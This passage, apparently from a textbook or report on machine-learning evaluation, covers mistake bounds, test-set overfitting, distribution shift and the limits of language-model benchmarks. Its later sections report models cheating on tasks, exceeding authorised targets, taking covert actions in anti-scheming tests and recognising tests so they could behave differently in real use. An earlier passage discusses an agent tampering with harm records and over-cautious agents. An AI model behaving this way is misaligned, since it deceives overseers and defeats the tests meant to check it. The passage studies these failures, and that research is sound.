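All these guarantees require the options considered to include the truth or something close to it. If no rule in the class is always right, the halving algorithm can eliminate every rule. In *Agnostic Online Learning*, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz instead compare a learner that makes random choices with the best rule in the class. For a finite class H and T inputs, if the labels don't depend on the learner's random choices, its expected number of mistakes exceeds that rule's by at most √(T ln|H|/2). With the million rules, this bound is about 263 extra mistakes in 10,000 scans, or 2.6%,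 and about 0.26% in a million scans.

Comparing a learner with the best fixed rule is less useful when the correct labels change. If doctors reversed the label of every scan halfway through, every fixed rule would be wrong on about half of the scans, and a learner could match the best one while making thousands of mistakes. A learner told about the change could start again with a full list of rules and make at most 20 more mistakes.

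In the check on harm, a true theory with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever is observed. Bengio and colleagues reply that with independent observations the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. However, a theory can predict the observations well and still be wrong about harm. Bengio and colleagues also hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, since a full account of the world would be too large to compute with.

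Excessive caution is also an open problem. A simple theory that fits all the data may predict harm from a harmless action, and Bengio and colleagues have no bound on how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. However, one person can supervise only so many agents, which limits how much agents can rely on asking people. Plaut answers that agents that ask when they need help require less supervision than agents that people must watch constantly, and that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision.

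Late feedback weakens the mistake bounds. If the radiologist's answers arrive in batches of 1,000, each batch with a mistake still halves the list of rules, so at most 20 batches can contain mistakes. But every scan in those batches could be wrong, which raises the limit from 20 mistakes to 20,000. If nobody discovers a missed nodule for years, the delay could cover every scan the hospital takes in the meantime. Sending doubtful scans to a radiologist gets answers sooner, but only for scans that the learner recognises as doubtful. Plaut recommends that an agent do nothing, or follow a safe fallback, until help arrives.

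The feedback may also be wrong. As long as the records of harm are accurate, the theories "this action causes harm" and "this action causes a record of harm" fit every observation equally well. An agent that relied on the second theory could avoid a record of harm by tampering with the records. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the check very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the check can reject an attempt to tamper before it succeeds.

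## What a test-set score says about new data

A benchmark is a fixed test set on which researchers compare many classifiers. A classifier's score on it estimates the classifier's error under the distribution that produced the test set. The same classifier can score differently on a new test set for three reasons, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate as follows. If P is the distribution behind the old test set and Q the one behind the new, then

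old test error − new test error = (old test error − error_P) + (error_P − error_Q) + (error_Q − new test error).

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. It grows when researchers repeatedly use the old test set to choose and adjust their classifiers, which pushes the measured error below the true error under P. The second is the effect of distribution shift. The third is sampling noise in the new, previously unused test set.

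Sampling noise is the easiest explanation to rule out. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most 1 percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval extends at most 2 points.

### Choosing the best of many classifiers

The held-out bound derived earlier covers one classifier, fixed before the test. Suppose a hospital instead tests k classifiers on the same m scans and keeps the one with the lowest test error. That classifier may simply have been lucky. The union bound over the k classifiers gives the same margin as the earlier bound for a finite class, with k in place of |H|:

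t = √(ln(k/δ)/(2m)).

For δ = 0.05, the margins in percentage points are:

| Classifiers tested | 10,000 test examples | 100 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 25 |

Only a large test set can support many comparisons. ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract visual puzzles, kept a private set of 100 tasks. By 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

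The formula assumes that the hospital fixes all k classifiers before it sees any scores. *The reusable holdout* (Google Research, 2015) points out that a team breaks this assumption when it changes its model in response to a score.

Using earlier test scores to build a new classifier can greatly inflate its score on the same test set. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new scans. A team submits 1,000 random sets of labels for 10,000 test scans. The best set will score about 51.6%, which is within the union bound's margin. But the team can also reverse every set that scored below 50% and then let all 1,000 vote on each scan. Each set is then right on about 50.4% of the test scans, and the majority vote is right on about 60%. With 10,000 submissions, the majority vote would be right on about 79% of the test scans, but still only 50%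 of new scans.

A union bound covers adaptive choices only if it includes every classifier the team might have submitted after any sequence of scores. Each score on m examples has m + 1 possible values, so round k could have up to (m + 1)^(k−1) different classifiers. For 100 rounds and 10,000 examples, this raises the margin from 1.9 to about 21 points.

Competition organisers can limit overfitting to the test set by revealing less about scores. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, computes public scores on one part of the test set and the final ranking on another. Users have reported on its forums that some public scores were inflated compared with the final ones. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed another method in *The Ladder* (2015), in which the leaderboard shows a team's new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best. The team with the random labels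 would then learn almost nothing from most of its submissions.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues looked for overfitting on two image benchmarks that had been used intensively for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs. The team had no unused test images from the original collections, so they collected new ones by repeating the process that had produced the originals.

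1. They took new candidate images from the original sources. For CIFAR-10 this was a larger collection called Tiny Images. For ImageNet it was the photo site Flickr, limited to photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals.
2. They matched the mix of search terms within each class.
3. They repeated the checking of labels. Two of the researchers took the role of the students who had labelled CIFAR-10, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the ImageNet candidates, as before.
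4. They sampled 2,000 images for the new CIFAR-10 test set and 10,000 for the new ImageNet one.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models in the table range from older methods to the best available at the time.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
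| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

These drops are too large to be explained by sampling noise. Recht and colleagues also considered overfitting an unlikely cause, because the ranking of the models hardly changed. Later models had more chance to adapt to the old test images, so overfitting should have made their progress look smaller on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out overfitting that inflated every model's old score by the same number of points.

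"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" gives direct evidence that small differences in how images are selected affect accuracy. It describes three new test sets drawn from the same candidate photographs, with incorrect labels removed by hand. The sets differ in selection frequency, the share of workers who said that a photograph showed the class in question. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on images with a frequency of at least 70%, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers chose most often. Because the three sets differ only in how clearly people can see the subject of each photograph, the 14-point range is an effect of distribution shift.

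### A bias in the replication

The first of these three sets was supposed to be as difficult as the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it was harder because each selection frequency was estimated from only about ten workers.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in one pile always lands heads, and every coin in the other is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, which is about one in a thousand of them. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails. In the same way, a mediocre Flickr photograph could enter the new test set because ten workers happened to like it. This was less likely for an original ImageNet photograph with the same measured frequency, because the original collection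 had already been filtered for quality.

In Engstrom and colleagues' simple model of this selection, the new test set is a mixture of images that match the original and images from the unfiltered pool. With one plausible choice of parameters, 29% of the images come from the unfiltered pool when 10 workers judge each image, and 9% when 40 do.

They then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the earlier measurements it had been slightly higher for the new images. After adjusting for this difference and for the remaining noise, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an average drop of 11.7 ± 1.0 points remained unexplained.

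The correction supports the view that shift caused most of the drop, and identifies the shift as a larger share of unclear photographs. But it weakens the argument against overfitting, because later models no longer show a clear advantage. After the correction, each point gained on the old test set corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one. The remaining 3.6 points of the drop could come from overfitting, from other kinds of shift, or from biases that Engstrom and colleagues did not model, such as some workers being stricter than others.

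### Accuracy on the line

When accuracy falls on new data, the size of the fall may be predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy under the new distribution Q against its accuracy under the original distribution P. For many pairs of distributions, the points lie close to a straight line.

The line is straightest on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the value that has a fraction a of a standard normal distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where further gains are small in percentage points.

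In the CIFAR-10 results above, the best network loses 2.9 points and the random-features method 12.5, but both fall by 0.45 on the probit scale. A line through these two models predicts that the ResNet will have 85.7% accuracy on the new test set, and the measured value is 85.2%. The argument about overfitting also depends on the scale. Better models lose less in percentage points, but on the probit scale the CIFAR-10 models lose equally, and the best ImageNet network loses slightly more than AlexNet (0.36 against 0.31), a difference about as large as the sampling noise.

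Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such a line. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier j has a skill sⱼ. The classifier labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(sⱼ − τ). Averaging over the images gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy of j) = (sⱼ − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

The probit accuracy on any such test set is a linear function of skill, so the probit accuracies on two such test sets are linear functions of each other. A harder test set lowers the line. The model assumes that the same images are difficult for all classifiers, so it cannot describe two classifiers with different weaknesses.

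Miller and colleagues measured how well a line fits with R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Data under P | Data under Q | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second replication, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The replication by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
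| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

To use the line, a hospital would need several classifiers whose accuracy it knows under both P and Q. It could then predict a new classifier's accuracy under Q from a test on P alone. The distance bounds discussed earlier cannot give such a prediction, because they only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be. But the line is only an observed pattern, so the prediction comes with no guarantee.

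Models with extra training data can depart from the line that relates accuracy on the old test set to accuracy on the new one. On the wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained only on wildlife. On the replicated CIFAR-10 set, ImageNet models used without any CIFAR-10 training also follow a different line, with a smaller gap between old and new accuracy. Miller and colleagues prove in a simple Gaussian setting that linear classifiers stay near one line if the data shifts in a random direction unrelated to the classifiers. This condition can fail if extra training data contains information about the direction, or if an adversary chooses the direction to hurt particular classifiers.

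### Where the relation breaks or reverses

Accuracy under Q does not always rise with accuracy under P. In the three-kinds example, the original classifier has 97.6% accuracy under P and 84.5% under Q, while the alternative that does better on rare scans has 95.8% under P and 94.5% under Q.

Models with the same accuracy under P can differ widely in accuracy under Q. Camelyon17 is a dataset for detecting tumour tissue in images of lymph-node slides, and its images from Q come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy under P ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Differences in staining and imaging between hospitals cause much of the shift.

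In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same dataset more closely. They took ten networks that differed only in the random start of their training, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained 24,000 variants with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. For many of the ten networks, higher accuracy under P went with lower accuracy at the new hospital once accuracy under P was high enough. Plotting all ten networks together after a fixed number of passes hides this pattern, which may be why earlier studies missed it. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations on four of five further datasets.

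Their explanation is that a feature can help under P and mislead under Q, like the technicians' marker in the earlier example. Relying more on such a feature raises accuracy under P and lowers it under Q. Choosing the classifier with the best score under P would then rule out the best classifiers for Q.

Wrong training labels can also reverse the relation between accuracy under P and accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, with colours that partly gave away the answer. They changed some labels at random and trained until the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Accuracy under P and accuracy with less informative colours rose together when few labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were. More than 400 networks trained on satellite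 images showed the same reversal when they had memorised noisy labels. Stopping training earlier restored a positive relation, though weaker than with clean labels.

To fit a wrong label, a network has to use features unrelated to the class. These do little harm under P, but their effects can add up when they all shift. Suppose a linear classifier has N irrelevant features, each with weight 1, and each shifts by −0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If an input's score was positive but at most 5, then by a theorem of Sanyal and colleagues the shift makes it negative with a probability of at least 46% when N is 20 and at least 94% when N is 40. More data does not necessarily help, because it also brings more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy under P and lowered it under Q.

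### Estimating accuracy without labels

Finding the line takes labelled data from Q, which a hospital may not have. The hospital can still check how often two classifiers agree on unlabelled scans. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek et al., 2022) reported that when accuracies lie on a line, the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks also lie on a line, with the same slope and intercept.

Suppose one pair of classifiers agrees on 90% of scans from P and 80% of scans from Q, and another pair agrees on 95% and 88.5%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points predicts that a classifier with 93% accuracy under P will have about 85% accuracy under Q. The hospital needs labels only for the scans from P used to measure the 93%.

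The method assumes that agreement between classifiers is as good a sign of correctness under Q as under P. In the earlier example of two scanners, nodules look bright on the old one and dark on the new one. Classifiers that all flag bright spots would agree on every scan from the new machine and be wrong every time. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a milder form of this problem. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly without misleading features but exceeded it with them, which made the estimate too optimistic.

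Other methods, such as average thresholded confidence (ATC), use the classifier's confidence. ATC chooses a threshold so that the share of labelled scans from P with confidence below it equals the error rate on P. It then estimates the error rate on Q as the share of scans from Q below the same threshold. In the three-kinds example, 2.4% of scans from P would fall below the threshold. Depending on which kinds these scans are, the estimate for Q could be anywhere from 1.3% to 24.7%, the range calculated earlier. ATC gives the correct answer, 15.5%, only if low confidence is as common within each kind as errors are.

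*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods by how well they rank models under a shift. The methods failed when groups in the data had a strong misleading association with the label. They did better on individual categories of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. There, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.68 to 0.92 for agreement and 0.74 to 0.88 for ATC (1 is a perfect ranking). However, a method can rank models perfectly and still overestimate the accuracy of all of them.

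### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested pneumonia detectors across three hospital systems, using 158,323 chest X-rays in total. As the title indicates, the detectors' performance at other hospitals varied.

Pooling data from several hospitals can make the test score misleading, because a detector may learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Medical studies often report the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and pneumonia affects 30% of patients at one and 1% at the other. A detector that only recognises the hospital has an AUC of about 0.78 on the pooled test set. Within either hospital, or at a third hospital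 it does not recognise, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar problem with COVID-19 detectors. The detectors were accurate on X-rays from the sources they had trained on but performed poorly on X-rays from other sources. The researchers attribute this to features such as the type of machine or the patient's position in it.

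Performance can also fall between datasets from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays collected between February 2020 and February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on test patients from that dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset of 5,893 patients, collected at the same institution between March 2020 and January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time alone may not explain the difference.

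### Recent vision and multimodal models

Many current models are trained on large collections of images and text, and answer questions about images in words. Miller and colleagues had already noted that extra training data makes it harder to distinguish familiar inputs from shifted ones. Tests of these models therefore usually compare performance on ordinary images with performance on deliberately unusual ones.

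In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scores 86.7% on ordinary images, 74.9% on one set of shifted images and 58.9% on a harder set. Guessing would give 50% if yes and no answers are equally common, which is consistent with the scores. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that the best model it tested reached only 37.9% on questions built around misleading cues. This shows that such cues still mislead models, but it is not a basis for predicting the error rate on ordinary images, where the cues are usually less common or point to the right answer.

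Models with similar scores on ordinary data can lose different amounts of accuracy when the data shifts. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models whose accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. In each pair, the model whose reasoning steps were better supported by the images lost 4–7% less accuracy on shifted data. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.83 between this support and performance under shift, but it calculates this from only eight models on three benchmarks, and the resulting 24 data points are not independent.

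Accuracy can rise while a model becomes less reliable. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, partly because unstable wrong answers changed to right ones. But the models also leaned more towards the other options on some answers they didn't change, and became overconfident in some wrong answers. The researchers selected images on which corruption changes the models' predictions, so the results do not show how common these failures are on typical images.

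## What benchmark scores say about language models in use

A language-model benchmark is a test set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a hospital tests a scan classifier, it draws the test set from the scans its own machines produce (the distribution P). Few language-model benchmarks have such a source. Their makers write the items, copy them from exams or collect them from older benchmarks, often with little regard to what people ask a model in use (Q). A general chatbot also has no declared operating conditions of the kind EASA requires in aviation, so Q includes whatever its users type.

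### What an error bar covers

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions. If a share s of n independent answers is correct, the standard error of the score is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a score of 90% on 1,000 questions, this is 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9%. The interval applies to further questions that the same people would have made in the same way, and gives no information about the model's score on other kinds of question that a user might ask.

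The interval is too narrow even for the imagined questions if they come in groups. A model that misunderstands a passage of text will probably get several questions about it wrong. Miller therefore adds a term for every pair of different questions in the same group, or cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel. If they always agree, each cluster counts as a single question.

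Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column below shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple error | Clustered error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
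| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures its population less precisely. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, researchers still typically report the simple errors.

### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school word problems meant to test reasoning, and a model is scored by whether its final number is correct. To conclude from a high score that a model reasons well, one has to assume that word problems represent reasoning and that a correct number shows that the model reasoned.

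Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Offer some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Choose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
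| Choose items only by random sampling | 7.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Error bars are calculated as if tasks had been sampled at random, but only a small minority of benchmark makers sampled them that way. Even they sampled from a space of tasks they had defined themselves.

Bean and colleagues cite the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict accuracy on problems with large numbers. Adding more AIME questions would narrow the error bar on the score but would not make it a better predictor of that accuracy.

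The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the most widely quoted.

### Memorised and faulty items

A held-out test estimates the error on new inputs only if the model has not trained on the test items. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems in which the model must change code so that hidden tests pass. The problems come from public code repositories, which many model developers use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, and that Google's model needed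 only a problem's identification number to do so.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in at least 82 (59.4%). Some tests required a function name or checked for features that the problem description did not mention. If none of those 82 problems could be solved legitimately, the highest legitimate score on the benchmark would be 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled in its reasoning release notes that named the parameter the hidden tests required.

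Memorised items raise a score and overly strict tests lower it, so the two faults can partly cancel, but this doesn't make the score more informative. OpenAI did not measure how much either fault changed the scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation. Its automated pipeline, with a final human check, flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. The best model failed only 19.7% of all tasks, so it must have passed at least 28% of the broken ones by the pipeline's count, or 42% by the engineers'. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions, because the tests for one type of broken task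 checked too little.

Faulty tests resemble concept shift, because the benchmark marks as wrong an answer that a user would accept, or the reverse.

### Reworded questions

Changing the names and numbers in a question shows whether a score depends on the original wording. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates to generate new versions. The models of the time did worse when the numbers changed, and adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

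*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to much harder problems from a university mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the original problems, but its accuracy fell by 19.6 points when a program changed the variables and constants. Developers have long since replaced the models tested in both studies, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current models.

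New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a drop of this kind does not prove memorisation. A fair comparison needs new versions that are as difficult as the originals for someone who has seen neither.

### The harness

A harness is the software that passes a benchmark's tasks to a model, carries out the model's replies and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, scored on how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026 for the same model on the same non-public games.

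| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only its own written notes. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. Switching harnesses changed the scores far more than sampling noise plausibly could, and both scores are correct for the system that produced them. The Standard harness suits comparisons because it gives every company's model the same interface, while the adapter is closer to how people use the model in OpenAI's own products.

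OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Comparing scores from different harnesses can therefore exaggerate progress. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web acknowledges that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that same harness.

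### Tasks beyond the suite's range

A benchmark says little about tasks harder than any it contains. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

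probability of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. METR (2026) calculates the uncertainty by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, which allows for clustering.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until autumn 2026. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls. METR (2026) obtained three different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

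| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement.

The curve is also a poor guide to high reliability. If h were 16 hours and β were 1, the formula would put the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes, but that figure would depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and a few failures on short tasks could change it completely. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The same number of examples, with no violations, certifies a rule as 0.99-valid. For the measurement to work, far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty, and both SWE-bench versions have many more faulty tasks than that.

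*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's update of these measurements. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

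### Failures too rare for a test

Safety claims often concern failures that should almost never happen. A model that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure has a failure rate under the test distribution of at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures, even without any shift. If some kinds of request are up to 20 times as common in use as in the tests, the bound rises to 0.6%, or up to 6 million failures. With no shift, a developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure per billion uses.

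Clustering weakens the evidence here too. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 variations on each of 100 scenarios, and a model fails either all variations of a scenario or none. The tests then provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3%.

OpenAI reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The strength of the 0% result depends on the number of cases tested. Zero failures in 100 independent cases would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%.

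### Forecasting rare failures

A test can yield more information if it records how close the model came to failing. A language model's answers to the same query vary, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability p as the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces no dangerous answer when tried once might still have a p of one in a million.

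Their forecast has three steps.

1. Estimate p for each test query, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to rarer queries than any in the test.

Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold step, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a p of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect such a line, but it does not guarantee that a particular model will follow one, or that ten queries reach far enough into the tail.

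Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the highest p among 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that accurate. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than sampling many answers but misses other harmful wordings.

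Small probabilities can add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecast accounts for the difference in scale between tests and use, but assumes that both draw queries from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study distribution shifts and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests, so a forecast for a billion uses would also have to extrapolate much further than they checked.

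### Safety training in unfamiliar tests

Developers also train models not to misbehave, and need to know whether the training works in situations it did not include. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) examines this for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the user or developer did not intend. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. They counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information.

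The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that differed from the training situations. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training therefore carried over to many situations it had not covered, but some serious failures remained. If ordinary use resembled the tests, a rate of 0.4% would mean 4 million covert actions in a billion uses. Ordinary use is probably different, since the researchers designed the environments to provoke such behaviour. The roughly 30-fold reduction is more useful, but it too could differ in ordinary use.

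The researchers could not rule out that part of the reduction in covert actions came from models recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning sometimes stated that they were probably in a test, and training made such statements more frequent. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning to indicate a test, and more common when they altered it to indicate that there was no test.

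### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. An evaluation-aware model can recognise the change from P to Q and behave differently because of it, whereas the classifiers in the earlier kinds of shift did not react to the change itself.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the inputs it classifies as real use and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of each kind correctly, its failure rate is 0.1% in tests and 0.9% in use. Inputs classified as real use make up 10% of the test distribution P and 90% of the use distribution Q, so their density ratio is 9, and the failure rate rises by the same factor. If the model classified every test correctly, the measured failure rate would be zero regardless of the rate in use, even with more tests of the same kind.

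*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. The models were asked directly whether they were looking at a test, so the results show that they could tell the difference, but not that they changed their behaviour because of it.

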